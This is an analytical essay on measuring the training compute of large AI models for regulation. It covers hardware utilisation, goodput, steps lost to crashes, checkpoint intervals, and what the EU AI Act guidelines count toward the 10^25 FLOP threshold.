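Chip time makes the test much more precise. The implied utilisation is 10.7 million hours divided by the hours in the cluster's records, which gives 43% for 25 million recorded hours and 30% for 35 million. If the result differs greatly from the developer's reported MFU, one of the inputs is wrong or the two figures cover different things.

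A moderate gap is normal, and the implied utilisation is usually the lower of the two. In Beam's pre-training, for example, the chips averaged 18% of peak while running steps, but dividing 6PD by the full chip time and peak speed gives 13%, mainly because of time lost to restarts and other jobs. Using 18% for the entire 21.9 days would give 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about 40% more than 6PD. If L covers the whole period, U has to be an average over that period too.

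A hardware count has to include the steps whose results were lost in crashes. Multiplying by goodput would remove them along with the idle time.

Published MFU figures can also reflect unusually good conditions. Tao and colleagues report the highest speed they observed for each model, and in those runs they assigned tokens to experts at random, which spreads the work evenly. One of their models ran about 9% slower with learned routing. MFU figures measured under such good conditions help engineers compare systems, but they would overstate the work done over months of real training.

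Attention can widen the gap further. If a developer includes attention in its MFU and an outsider checks the figure with 6PD, which leaves attention out, the outsider's estimate of utilisation will be too low even if both have the right chip time. Hardware failures probably explain little of the gap in Llama's case. They occurred about every three hours, but Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that they reduced MFU by 1%.

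The two methods roughly agree. Erben and colleagues compared them for 23 models whose developers had disclosed the necessary details, and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4. Full recomputation could produce a gap of that size, but so could a mistaken assumption about utilisation or number format.

### The case for counting everything

The best argument for a hardware count is that it relies on physical records. Purchase orders, cluster logs and cloud bills show the number and type of chips and the hours they ran, and a developer needs those records anyway to manage its costs. The count includes work that was later judged useless, so a developer cannot lower its total by reclassifying a failed stretch of training as an experiment. A rule that counts only retained or useful work requires someone to decide which work qualifies.

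The method also works for unfamiliar ways of training. Erben and colleagues mention AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which learned by playing against itself and ran its network many times to evaluate positions before each move. A formula of six operations per parameter and training example would miss most of those passes, but the cluster's records included the chips that executed them. The same is true of a language model's rollouts in reinforcement learning. This advantage depends on measuring what the chips executed. If the developer instead calculates U from 6P and the number of training tokens, the hardware estimate omits the same passes.

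Physical records cannot show what a particular operation was for, which becomes a problem if a law excludes some techniques. They also omit work done on other companies' chips, for example when a developer pays to have a closed model generate training data. The records can become unwieldy in large clusters. Erben and colleagues expect a hardware failure about every half hour in a cluster of 100,000 chips. They suggest that regulators accept the total running time and averages for the number of working chips and their utilisation, instead of a log for every chip.

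The main objection is that an inefficient developer will appear to have trained a larger model. Suppose two companies train the same model on the same data, which takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP without recomputation. One has enough memory to store all the intermediate values and reports that figure. The other recomputes them and reports almost 10.7 × 10^24, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25, even though the two models have the same abilities. The rule could also burden developers with older or cheaper chips more, because those chips tend to have less memory.

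This objection applies only to some kinds of inefficiency. A slow network makes a run last longer but also lowers utilisation, so N × L × H × U stays the same as long as the developer measures U. Idle chips likewise add nothing to the total, unless someone applies an assumed or unrepresentative utilisation to the whole rental period. Extra arithmetic, such as recomputation, padding and steps that the run later lost, does raise a correct hardware count.

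Defenders of the hardware count can reply that it is meant to measure how much computing took place, not the size or ability of the model. They can add that developers already have a reason to limit waste because it is expensive. Tao and colleagues recommend full recomputation only where a model would not otherwise fit in memory, because it reduced their speed by a fifth. Recomputation adds at most about a third to the count, and anyone who knows how much of the forward pass the program repeated can subtract it.

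That reply is convincing for recomputation but weaker for lost steps, which have no fixed limit. A run that repeatedly fell back to old checkpoints could execute twice the arithmetic that its final weights required, and the hardware total alone would not distinguish it from a run that trained on twice as much data. A developer can make the difference visible by publishing both MFU and HFU, averaged over the whole run against the same peak. HFU divided by MFU is the ratio of the arithmetic the chips executed to the arithmetic the model required, which is 1.39 for the runs in *Deep Ignorance*.

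## Counting only the work that was retained

Comparing HFU with MFU shows lost steps only if the developer excludes them from MFU. Reflection AI's 18% figure for Beam, for instance, averages over every step the chips executed, including any that were later lost. A count of retained work, sometimes called committed work, excludes lost steps, so a stretch of training repeated after a rollback counts only once.

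Retained work would be easy to calculate if developers published the number of steps they lost. They usually publish a share of time instead, called goodput or the effective training time ratio (ETTR), which doesn't separate time spent on lost steps from time when chips were idle.

### What goodput and ETTR measure

Reflection AI defines goodput as the time spent on steps retained in the final training trajectory, divided by the total duration of the run. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines ETTR as productive training time divided by the wall-clock time of a job. The two ratios are the same if "productive" means "retained", but authors disagree about which time is productive and when to start measuring the total.

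A hypothetical job waits 5 hours in a queue and then occupies its chips for 95 hours. It spends 86 of those hours on steps that it keeps, 3 on steps that it later loses, 4 waiting for restarts, and 2 paused to save checkpoints. Its goodput by Reflection AI's definition is 86/95, or 91%.

*MoFa* (2025), a method for predicting the speed of large training runs, would give the same ETTR. It subtracts the time spent on start-up, repairs, lost steps and saving, but does not count time in the queue because it assumes that a pre-training job has priority on the cluster. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024), a study of clusters at Meta, counts queue time because many jobs compete for the same machines. Adding the five hours in the queue to the total lowers the ratio to 86%.

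*Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) measures the share of time a job spends on new training data. Its formula subtracts start-up and recovery but has no term for saving checkpoints, so the invented job would score 88/95, or 93%. The paper also classes all recovery time as idle, including the part in which the chips repeat lost steps. That part is computation. (Strictly, the run keeps the repeated steps and loses the originals, but both take about the same time.)

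The same job's score therefore ranges from 86% to 93%, depending on the definition. It executed steps for 89 hours and lost 3 hours' worth, so it discarded 3.4% of its executed work under every definition.

Some formulas for ETTR depart further from what a log would show. *Sparse Checkpointing for Fast and Reliable MoE Training* (2024) approximates the recovery time after a failure as half the interval between checkpoints. That accounts for the lost steps but leaves out the wait for a restart. The formula in *ByteCheckpoint* (2024) simplifies to

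ETTR = (I/2) / (I + S + R)

where I is the training time between two checkpoints, S is the time to save one and R is the time to load one. The result is always below 50%, because the formula describes a single interval in which a failure occurs and wipes out, on average, half the progress. It is useful for comparing two checkpointing systems, but no one should set it beside a figure for a whole run.

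The meaning of "goodput" varies even more. *Revisiting Reliability* defines it as the productive work that a whole cluster completes per unit of time, so it isn't a percentage. Google's *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (2025) uses the term for a combination of three measures: how often a job has all its chips available at once, how well the surrounding software keeps it running, and how effectively the program uses the hardware. The third measure resembles utilisation, so a run could lose no steps and still have low goodput in Google's sense because its program was slow.

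### Where Beam's missing time went

Reflection AI reports four goodput figures for Beam:

| Stage | Duration | Goodput |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, whole run | 21.9 days | 77.0% |
| Pre-training, last 20% of steps | 3.4 days | 92.3% |
| Mid-training, texts of up to 32,000 tokens | 69.0 hours | 81.3% |
| Mid-training, texts of up to 512,000 tokens | 24.8 hours | 86.1% |

The company stopped pre-training on purpose before the last fifth of the steps and relaunched it with its accumulated fixes. It had changed alert thresholds, adjusted how often checkpoints were saved and improved the detection of faulty hardware. Goodput rose from 73.2% to 92.3%. Each retained step used the same arithmetic before and after, so the fixes saved time and money without changing the model's retained compute.

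Over all of pre-training, 23% of the time is 5.0 days. Reflection AI does not say how many of those days went into lost steps, but its other figures allow an estimate. The run retained about 473,000 steps in 16.9 productive days, or roughly 3.1 seconds per step. A crash at a random moment between checkpoints 250 steps apart loses 125 steps on average, or about six and a half minutes of work.

| Use of the 5.0 days | Days | Share of the run |
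|---|---|---|
| Other jobs on the cluster (reported) | 1.7 | 8% |
| 103 waits, at the median of 9.7 minutes (estimate) | 0.7 | 3% |
| 103 rollbacks, at 125 steps each (estimate) | 0.5 | 2% |
| Remainder | 2.2 | 10% |

Most of the remainder probably comes from waits far longer than the median. Several power failures took down the whole cluster, and a software bug left the job hanging after network cards failed, until a timeout ended it. The estimate of lost steps is rough because engineers changed the checkpoint frequency during the run and crashes may not have been spread evenly between checkpoints.

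On this estimate, a little under 3% of the steps that Beam's chips executed were discarded. Reading 77% goodput as 23% discarded FLOP would overstate the loss about eightfold. The 77% also depends on whether the run's duration includes the cluster's other jobs. Reflection AI gives an effective duration of 20.2 days without them, which would raise goodput to about 83%.

Goodput also doesn't reflect the time lost to slow steps after each restart. Reflection AI counts these steps as productive, so the slowdown lowers the average MFU instead. The run took a median of 50 minutes to return to 95% of normal speed, and in 19 cases it crashed again before recovering its speed.

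Goodput alone is a poor measure of how much a run computed. In mid-training, the stage with the longest texts had higher goodput than the stage before it (86.1% against 81.3%) but lower median MFU (7.7% against 13.7%). Multiplying goodput by MFU gives 6.6% of peak for the longest texts and 11.1% for the shorter ones. This comparison somewhat understates the work on long texts, because Reflection AI's MFU leaves out attention.

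Reflection AI's three measures of progress (batches, updates and the final chain of checkpoints) can differ after a crash. Suppose a run saves a checkpoint at step 1,000, crashes halfway through step 1,250, returns to the checkpoint and continues without trouble to step 2,000. The data loader has supplied 2,250 batches and the optimiser has made 2,249 updates, but the final chain contains 2,000 steps, and only those are retained work. A developer that reads its token count from the data loader would overstate the retained tokens by 12.5%.

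The company also warns against judging a run by how often recovery succeeds. A run can lose many steps before it recovers and resumes useful work.

### Failures in other large runs

Meta's log of the Llama 3 405B training run, which used up to 16,384 H100s, has been a standard reference since 2024. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites Meta's count of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one every 3.1 hours. According to *MoFa*, more than half involved the GPUs, and GPU memory was a particular source of trouble. Wan and colleagues cite 2.78 hours between failures for the same run. That implies about 466 interruptions, so their figure probably includes planned ones.

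Large clusters fail often even when each chip is reliable, because one broken chip usually stops the whole job. If chips fail independently, the mean time between failures for the cluster is the mean for one chip divided by the number of chips. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FFTrainer*, put the mean for a GPU at about 80,000 hours, or nine years. A cluster of 16,384 such GPUs would have a mean of 4.9 hours and a 46% chance of at least one failure in any three hours. Faults in networks, power supplies and software cause additional failures.

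ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, reports a much higher ETTR than Beam's goodput. Wan and colleagues describe ByteRobust, ByteDance's system for detecting faults and restarting jobs, and report on two pre-training runs on 9,600 Nvidia GPUs. One run trained a model with over 70 billion parameters for three months, and the other trained a mixture-of-experts model with over 200 billion for one month. Cumulative ETTR levelled off at up to 97%, then fell somewhat when engineers introduced new code for long texts and the hardware began to fail more often.

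Much of the gain comes from faster restarts. ByteRobust keeps spare machines ready, so a job doesn't have to wait for the scheduler to find and prepare replacements. It also removes a whole group of suspect machines at once instead of looking for the broken one while thousands of others sit idle. When engineers change the training code, ByteRobust updates the program without rebuilding the environment on each machine. In a test, this was 11 times faster than a full restart.

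The system also saves a checkpoint after every step, both in each machine's own memory and in another machine's, so a failure should destroy very little completed work. In a test with a 70-billion-parameter model on 2,048 GPUs, ordinary checkpointing at every step cut training speed to 40% of normal, while ByteRobust kept it above 99%. The 3% of time that ByteDance's ETTR leaves out is therefore almost entirely idle time.

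The gap between ByteDance's 97% and Beam's 77% exaggerates the difference between the two companies. ByteDance's figure is the highest level that the cumulative ratio reached and held, while Beam's covers the whole run, including 1.7 days of other jobs. Beam's 92.3% over the last 3.4 days is a closer comparison. ByteDance also keeps spare machines idle until something breaks, and its ratio doesn't count them because it is based on the job's own running time.

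Training jobs also stop for reasons other than broken hardware. ByteDance recorded roughly 55,000 incidents across 778,135 training jobs of all sizes in three months. Engineers' own changes to code or data accounted for 17% of them. Errors in CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its chips, accounted for 36%, and jobs that hung without an error message accounted for 10%. After a manual restart, engineers sometimes return to an earlier step to check that the new code reproduces the old losses exactly, so the chips execute the same steps twice although nothing had failed.

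Lablup provides the most direct measurement of lost work. It was one of five companies that operated a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 chips in Korea, 480 of which were used to train Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter language model. For each of 23 runs that ended abnormally, Lablup measured the time between the last checkpoint and termination. The runs lost an average of 0.98 hours each, for a total of 22.6 of 1,294 training hours, or 1.7%.

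Even 1.7% may be slightly too high as a measure of discarded computation, because a job that hung before it ended was idle for part of the interval. Lablup separately measured the time to load a checkpoint and training data, which averaged 33 minutes per restart. This is also idle time, so it doesn't belong in the 1.7%.

The number of chip-hours between interruptions makes runs of different sizes easier to compare:

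| Run | Chips | Time between interruptions | Chip-hours per interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 51,000 |
| ByteDance, model of over 70 billion parameters | 9,600 | about 12 hours | about 120,000 |
| Beam pre-training | 6,144 | 5.1 hours | 31,000 |
| Solar Open | 480 | 56 hours | 27,000 |

The counts aren't strictly comparable, because Llama's covers only unexpected interruptions, while ByteDance's 175 incidents include manual restarts. Still, the variation is large enough to show that the number of chips alone doesn't determine how often a run stops. Reflection AI likewise found that how often its runs stopped depended more on the cluster than on its own training software.

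### How often to save a checkpoint

A developer can reduce lost work by saving more often, but each save may hold up training. Young's formula gives the interval that minimises the combined loss of time. Let T be the time between checkpoints, δ the time that one save takes and M the mean time between failures. Saving takes a share of δ/T of the time. A failure strikes halfway through an interval on average and costs T/2, so lost steps take a share of T/(2M). The sum of the two is smallest when

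T = √(2δM)

If a save takes one minute and failures are three hours apart, the best interval T is √(2 × 1 × 180), or about 19 minutes. The run spends about 5% of its time saving and loses about 5% of its work. These two shares are always equal at the best interval, but only the lost work is discarded computation, because the chips are idle while the program saves.

The formula omits the wait for a restart, but including it makes little difference to the choice of interval. *MoFa* derives a version that includes it. The average repair time in its data from clusters with thousands of GPUs is just under four minutes, which changes the best interval in the example from 19 minutes to 18.

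Real failures are less regular than the formula assumes. In Lablup's data, some runs ended within minutes of a checkpoint because an operator chose to stop them then, while others crashed two or three hours after the last save. During most of Solar Open's training, the program saved every 133.5 minutes, although a save took only about 18 seconds and failures were 56 hours apart. Young's formula gives an optimal interval of 45 minutes for those values. With the longer interval, the expected time spent saving checkpoints and redoing lost work was 2.2% of training time, compared with about 1.3% at the optimum. In the last phase, operators shortened the interval to 81.5 minutes, which brought this percentage within 0.1 percentage points of the optimum for that phase.

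At the best interval, the share of lost work is √(δ/(2M)). Making saving 100 times faster can therefore cut the loss by a factor of ten. Quadrupling the number of chips without making them more reliable doubles the loss, because M falls to a quarter. Developers of large runs therefore try to save in the background while training continues. Reflection AI reports a negligible effect on training speed and ByteDance reports less than 1%, but the method needs spare bandwidth. When Zhao and colleagues tested ordinary background saving on their hardware, the copying competed with training so heavily that each step took seven times as long. They then built a system that removes duplicate data from checkpoints and sends the rest when the training network is idle.

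Zhao and colleagues also separate the losses into saving, recovery and rollback. They calculate that a cluster which fails every three hours and saves every 30 minutes loses 19% of its utilisation even if saving takes no time. This implies a recovery time of about 24 minutes, so 7 of the 19 percentage points come from lost steps and 12 from waiting during recovery. A single goodput figure of 81% would not separate these two losses.

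### From chip time to retained work

To see how the measures combine, suppose a developer uses 10,000 chips for 30 days, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s. The chips execute training steps 90% of the time and are idle for the rest. During steps, HFU is 50%. The model requires 75% of the executed arithmetic, and the other 25% is recomputation. The final weights retain the updates from 95% of the executed steps.

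| Quantity | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Peak capacity | 10,000 × 2.592 million seconds × 10^15 | 2.59 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Executed work | × 0.90 × 0.50 | 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Model FLOP in all steps | × 0.75 | 8.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Model FLOP in retained steps | × 0.95 | 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

The general formula is

C = N × L × H × s × U × m × r

where N × L × H is the peak capacity, as in the hardware count. The share of time in which the chips execute steps is s, and U is HFU during those steps. The model's share of the executed FLOP is m, and r is the share of steps retained. If lost and retained steps run at the same speed, s × r is goodput and U × m is MFU, so a developer can also multiply peak capacity by goodput and MFU. That is the calculation which gave about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP for Beam.

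The retained work in the invented run is the executed work multiplied by r (0.95), or 1.11 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the EU's threshold of 10^25. A common mistake would be to multiply by goodput instead, which is 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%. Executed work already excludes idle time, so this would subtract idle time twice and give 9.97 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold.

Discarded work made up 5% of the FLOP the chips executed, or 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Treating the 14.5% shortfall in goodput as discarded FLOP would almost triple that figure.

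Counting retained work also requires deciding whether to include recomputation. Retained steps in this run took 1.11 × 10^25 FLOP with recomputation and 8.3 × 10^24 without it. Apart from attention, the smaller figure equals 6PD if D counts each retained batch once. So for a simple pre-training run, the retained count without recomputation equals the total under the narrowest rule, but the developer gets it from the run's logs and checkpoints instead of from a formula.

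### Retained work as a regulatory measure

The main reason to regulate by retained work is that hardware failures don't make a model more capable. Suppose two companies train the same model without recomputation, and the retained steps take 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP. One loses 1% of its executed steps and executes 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP in total. The other has a less reliable power supply, loses 5% and executes 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP. If all executed steps are counted, only the second company passes 10^25 FLOP, although the two models could be identical.

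A developer can also estimate retained work before training starts, from the planned number of steps, but it can't know how many steps it will lose to crashes. If the total included those lost steps, a run planned to stay below a threshold might cross it in the last days of training.

The checkpoints also provide some evidence. Each one records the state of the run at one step, so an auditor could in principle follow the chain from the first weights to the last. Keeping the whole chain would be expensive, though. Beam's pre-training would have produced about 1,900 checkpoints of 7.7 terabytes each, or nearly 15 petabytes. A developer would probably keep only a few, and the auditor would have to rely on the developer's logs for the rest.

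The main objection is that the developer decides which steps to keep. Suppose a company trains to 9 × 10^24 FLOP, dislikes the result, returns to the halfway checkpoint and trains the second half again with different data. Its chips have executed 1.35 × 10^25 FLOP, even without recomputation, but only 9 × 10^24 of that produced the final weights. A retained count excludes the abandoned half, just as it would exclude work lost to a power failure, although the abandoned half may have helped the company choose the new data. ByteDance's deliberate rollbacks to test new code are a small, ordinary example of a developer learning from steps and then discarding them.

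Adding the retained totals of related models can count the same work twice. If a developer releases two models that branch from the same checkpoint, both totals include the training steps before that checkpoint.

Newer recovery methods can make it unclear which work was retained. *LayerCheck* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that saves each layer of a model only when it has changed enough since its last save. After a crash, the program restores every layer from its own latest copy and continues with the next step, without rolling the run back. If the run crashes after step 1,249, one layer might be restored from step 1,240 and another from step 1,060. The work done between those two steps is then retained in the first layer but lost in the second.

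Sun and colleagues found that the loss after such a restart was within 0.54% of the loss in an uninterrupted run, so the mixture seems to do little harm, at least in the post-training runs they studied. A regulator could count every step that the run did not repeat, but "retained" would then no longer mean that a step's full effect is in the final weights.

When steps are lost to ordinary failures, counting all executed steps gives nearly the same total as counting only retained ones. Lost steps took 1.7% of training time for Solar Open and probably just under 3% of the executed steps for Beam, and a system that saves after every step can bring the share close to zero. These amounts are within the 5% tolerance that the Frontier Model Forum proposes for approximations, and far below the one-third that full recomputation can add. A rule that excluded lost steps would require detailed logs and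 would change the outcome only for models very close to a threshold.

Deliberate rollbacks can be much larger, and excluding them is the hardest to justify. A regulator that wanted to use retained work could exclude steps lost to faults but still count those that a developer chose to abandon. It would then need to know why each rollback happened, which can't be determined from the FLOP total. It would be simpler to require developers to report both the retained and the executed total, and to explain any gap of more than a few per cent.

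## Counting all compute that contributed to capability

A count of retained steps leaves out the compute used to generate and filter training data, which can exceed the compute used to train on it. The EU's rule is broader and in principle covers all the compute that made a model more capable, including some whose results the developer discarded.

Article 51 of the AI Act sets the threshold of 10^25 FLOP for the "cumulative amount of computation" used in training but does not define the phrase. Recital 111 comes closest to defining it. (Recitals are the numbered paragraphs of a law's preamble, which help courts interpret the articles but impose no duties.) Under this recital, the total includes computation used before deployment for "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model", such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

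The European Commission added the details in Annex A.1 of its July 2025 guidelines. It considered training methods too varied and fast-changing to list completely, so it gave a general rule that providers (the companies that put models on the market) should count all compute that "contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". This test differs slightly from the recital's because it depends on results rather than intentions. For example, a failed attempt to improve a model was intended to enhance its capabilities but may have contributed nothing to them.

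The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give the final interpretation of the Act. However, the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

The Commission can amend the guidelines at any time, but there is no clear sign that it has. In May 2026 its own page still offered the version of 18 July 2025. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026, which is probably a mistake for 2025. The amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026 left the provisions on general-purpose models in place, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*. The Commission's *General FAQ* repeats the guidelines' criterion for general-purpose models. CADE's *European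 Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, has also published answers on compute thresholds and systemic risk.

### Two definitions of training compute

The annex defines training compute in two ways because the guidelines use it to answer two questions. One is whether a model is general-purpose. The Commission's indicative criterion is that the model took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. For this question, the provider counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates".

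A provider assessing whether a model may pose systemic risk has to count cumulative compute, which also includes other work that contributed to the model's capability. This rule applies to every model being assessed, so the provider doesn't have to know the result before choosing a definition.

Suppose the parameter updates of a small language model took 9 × 10^22 FLOP, and generating private training text for it took another 2 × 10^22. Its cumulative compute is 1.1 × 10^23, but only the 9 × 10^22 is compared with the 10^23 criterion, so the model falls short. For a much larger model close to 10^25, the compute used to generate the text would also count.

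The narrower definition is less clear about reinforcement learning. Generating a rollout changes no weights, but the update that follows could not happen without it, so a provider could argue either way about whether the rollout contributes "directly". The cumulative definition avoids this problem because rollouts clearly contribute to what the model can do.

### Why rejected samples count

If a provider generates 100 samples of private training data and trains on the best 10, the Commission expects it to count the forward passes for all 100, reasoning that the provider had to generate all 100 to obtain those 10.

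Generating training samples can easily take more compute than training on them. Suppose a model generates 100 samples of T tokens each, 10 of which are kept for training, and the generating model and the model being trained each have P active parameters. Generating a token takes about 2P FLOP and training on it takes 6P, so generating all 100 samples takes 200PT FLOP, while one pass of training on the 10 kept takes 60PT. A provider that counted only the generation of those 10 would report 20PT for generation and leave out 180PT.

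More generally, if the provider keeps a share k of its samples, generation takes 2P/k FLOP for each token it uses. When k is one third, generation and training take the same amount of compute. With a stricter filter, most of the compute goes into generation, unless the provider trains on the same data several times.

Erben and colleagues object that rejection rates vary too much for such a count to be consistent. One company might keep the best of 10 answers and another the best of 100, so the same text could add 10 or 100 times the compute needed to generate it once. A company that buys its data may not know how many samples the seller rejected. An earlier draft of the guidelines, the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), acknowledged this difficulty and let providers use reasonable estimates if they documented their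 method. The final version has a general error margin of 30% instead.

The rule applies only to synthetic data that is not publicly accessible. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because it may be indistinguishable from other public data. That is a good reason to exclude synthetic text collected from the web, where nobody can reliably tell which pages a model wrote, but a poor reason to exclude data the provider generated itself. Suppose a company uses 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP for parameter updates and 2 × 10^24 for generating data. If it keeps the data private, its total is 1.05 × 10^25, above the threshold. If it publishes the data, its total falls to 8.5 × 10^24 under a literal reading of the annex, although the model is the same.

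### Merged and inherited weights

Developers sometimes merge trained models by averaging their weights, or start a new model from the weights of an old one. In both cases, the Commission counts the compute that produced the earlier weights toward the new model's total. If a company trains two models separately with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each and merges them, the merged model's total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which exceeds the threshold even though neither original model did.

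Erben and colleagues also add up the compute of merged models, but they count a shared starting point only once. If two models began from the same base, trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and each was then trained with another 10^24 FLOP, the total is 7 × 10^24 FLOP. They warn that even this total can overstate the result, because merging usually improves a model by much less than the added compute would suggest.

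Erben and colleagues depart from the Commission's rule in one case, where ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each serve as the starting point for one mixture-of-experts model. The Commission's rule adds up the compute behind the inherited weights, which gives 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the ten, or 10^25 FLOP, because they argue that such a mixture-of-experts model mostly reuses existing abilities. They concede that a developer could exploit this by hiding compute in many slightly smaller models.

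### What providers may leave out

The Commission gives six examples of compute that a provider need not count, and notes that the list may change as technology evolves.

| Compute that need not count | Reason in the annex |
|---|---|
| Generating publicly accessible synthetic data | It may be indistinguishable from other public data |
| Evaluations, red-teaming and other purely diagnostic work | It does not enhance the model's capabilities |
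| Exploratory research and failed data experiments | It helps only through lessons that people learn |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | None |
| Training a reward model or value function | None |
| Recomputation | None beyond its purpose, which is to save memory |

Red-teaming means trying to provoke a model into harmful or unwanted behaviour. If the developer trains the model on the resulting conversations, red-teaming is no longer purely diagnostic, and the compute used to generate those conversations should count.

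The exclusions for teachers and reward models cover only the compute used to train them. When a teacher generates private training text, its forward passes count as data generation. The annex does not mention forward passes used to score rollouts with a reward model or to compute a teacher's probabilities, but the general rule seems to include them, since the model being trained learns from the results.

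The Commission leaves out a teacher's training "whether or not" the teacher is the same model as the student. If a company trains a model on the model's own outputs, the sensible reading is that the company does not count the model's pre-training twice. A literal reading would let the company subtract the pre-training entirely, which can't be the intention, because pre-training also updated the finished model's weights.

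The April draft's limits on what to count were based mainly on time. It excluded research, small test runs and tuning that came before the main pre-training run, and methods that improve a model only when people use it. Its section on cumulative compute did not exclude teachers, reward models, recomputation or public synthetic data. Replacing the time limit was an improvement, because an experiment that only teaches the developers something has the same effect on the model whether it runs a week before pre-training starts or a week after.

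### Whether the list is consistent

A compute count can consistently exclude failed experiments while including rejected samples. When a program selects 10 samples out of 100, the comparison directly determines what goes into the training data. A failed experiment affects the model only if someone studies it and changes the plan. What they learn may also help with many later models, and nobody could say how much of the experiment's compute belongs to each.

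But together, the two rules make the count depend on how a provider groups its samples. If it keeps one sample out of 100, the compute for all 100 counts, but if it keeps none and treats the batch as a failed experiment, none of that compute counts. The annex does not define how large an experiment is, so a provider could divide one generation run into small batches. If each sample had a 10% chance of passing the filter, about 35% of batches of ten would contain no usable samples. Treating those batches as failed experiments would lower the count by about a third, even though the run used the same amount of compute. To prevent this, the Commission would have to treat the whole run as one activity.

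The exclusion for lessons also applies only if a human learns them. Suppose a program tests 50 data mixtures on copies of a model and adopts the best one for the rest of the run. A strict reading would include the 49 losing trials, because they resemble rejected samples more than research: the program used their results to choose the mixture, and no person had to draw a conclusion.

The Commission's exclusion of the compute used to train teacher models is harder to reconcile with the rest of its approach. It counts rejected samples because they were necessary, but training the teacher was also necessary for the student to learn from it. The teacher also influences the student directly by supplying its training material, rather than through lessons that people learn.

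The exclusion has practical reasons. A teacher model may be used to train many students, and its developer may not disclose its training compute. Erben and colleagues mention UltraFeedback, a dataset built with 17 models, many of them closed. They argue that even with complete records, it would be exceptionally difficult to work out how much a helper model's compute improved the data it produced.

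Those reasons are weak when a company trains a teacher for a single student, because the company has the figures and doesn't need to divide the teacher's compute among several students. If it never releases the teacher, the compute used to train it might not appear in any released model's total. The first principle in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) would avoid this by starting from all the compute a project used.

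The exclusion for value functions has the same weakness. A value function can be as large as the model it helps train and can learn from the same rollouts, so training it can take a similar amount of compute. It is also closely tied to that one model, so it is hard to regard as a shared resource.

Beam's teachers were specialised versions of itself. In such a project, the amount of compute counted can depend heavily on which weights the student starts from. The specialists' training need not count if the student starts from the common base model, but if it starts from one specialist's weights, that specialist's training counts as inherited compute, even if both students end up with similar abilities.

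Recomputation is the easiest exclusion to defend. Unlike rejected samples, it doesn't even give a filter something to choose from.

### Steps lost in a rollback

The annex does not mention training steps that a run executes and then loses. Whether they count depends on what "directly contributing to parameter updates" means.

A provider could include the lost steps on the grounds that they did update parameters. The optimiser changed the weights at step 1,249, even though the run then crashed. The Commission's general formula for counting operations supports this reading, since it multiplies the operations in a full pass by the number of passes "made during training", and the chips made the lost passes too. The list of exclusions also covers recomputation but not lost steps, though the Commission presents the list only as examples.

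The case for leaving out training steps lost to a crash, such as a power failure, is that the general rule counts only compute that contributed to capability, and these steps contributed nothing. After the rollback, their updates are no longer part of the model, which learns from the repeated steps instead. The argument for counting rejected samples does not apply, because the provider did not need the crash to obtain the later weights.

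Erben and colleagues use almost the same phrase but refer to updates "in the final deployed model", which suggests that lost steps should be left out. The Commission refers only to updates "in the model". It may have chosen the broader wording deliberately or just shortened the phrase.

For hardware failures, leaving out lost steps fits the purpose of the rule better, and it usually changes the total by a few per cent. Deliberate rollbacks can change it far more. For the company that discarded half its run and trained it again with different data, the total is 1.35 × 10^25 if every update counts when it happens. If the abandoned half taught the staff something but left nothing in the weights, the exclusion for human lessons brings the total back to 9 × 10^24. The guidelines don't make clear which side of the threshold such a provider is on.

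### The Joint Research Centre study's boundary

Erben and colleagues propose a different test, which counts only work specific to one model. A computation counts if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. Computation used to produce data that could train another model equally well does not count, just as nobody counts the effort behind an ordinary dataset.

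The clearest case Erben and colleagues give is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself. Searching through possible continuations took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move, while training on the move took about 10^11. Counting only the training passes would therefore include less than 0.2% of the compute. Erben and colleagues count all of it, because the positions from self-play were useful mainly to the version of the program that had just produced them. The Commission's general rule would also count all of it, although a program that only plays Go is not a general-purpose model.

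The other case is Tülu 405B, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its developers used direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Several outside models and the model itself wrote answers to a set of prompts, and another model graded them. The reference model, a frozen copy of the model being trained, then calculated the probability of each answer in the resulting pairs. During training, the model learned to favour the better answers relative to those probabilities.

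Erben and colleagues exclude the compute used to produce the prompts, answers and grades because other developers could reuse that data. They count the training itself and the reference model's calculations, which are useful only for this model. Together these took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the compute used in the model's earlier training, and raised its average benchmark score from 58.2 to 61.2. The Commission's rule would also count the forward passes that generated the answers if the developers kept the data private.

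The reusability test is weak here because some of the answers came from the model itself, so they depended on its state much as rollouts do. Erben and colleagues still class these answers as reusable, although they count self-play toward the total. The distinction makes sense if "current state" means the state during the training loop, since the model wrote the answers before the loop began. But a developer could then reduce its total by generating practice material in advance.

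The two approaches differ mainly on generated data and on helper models:

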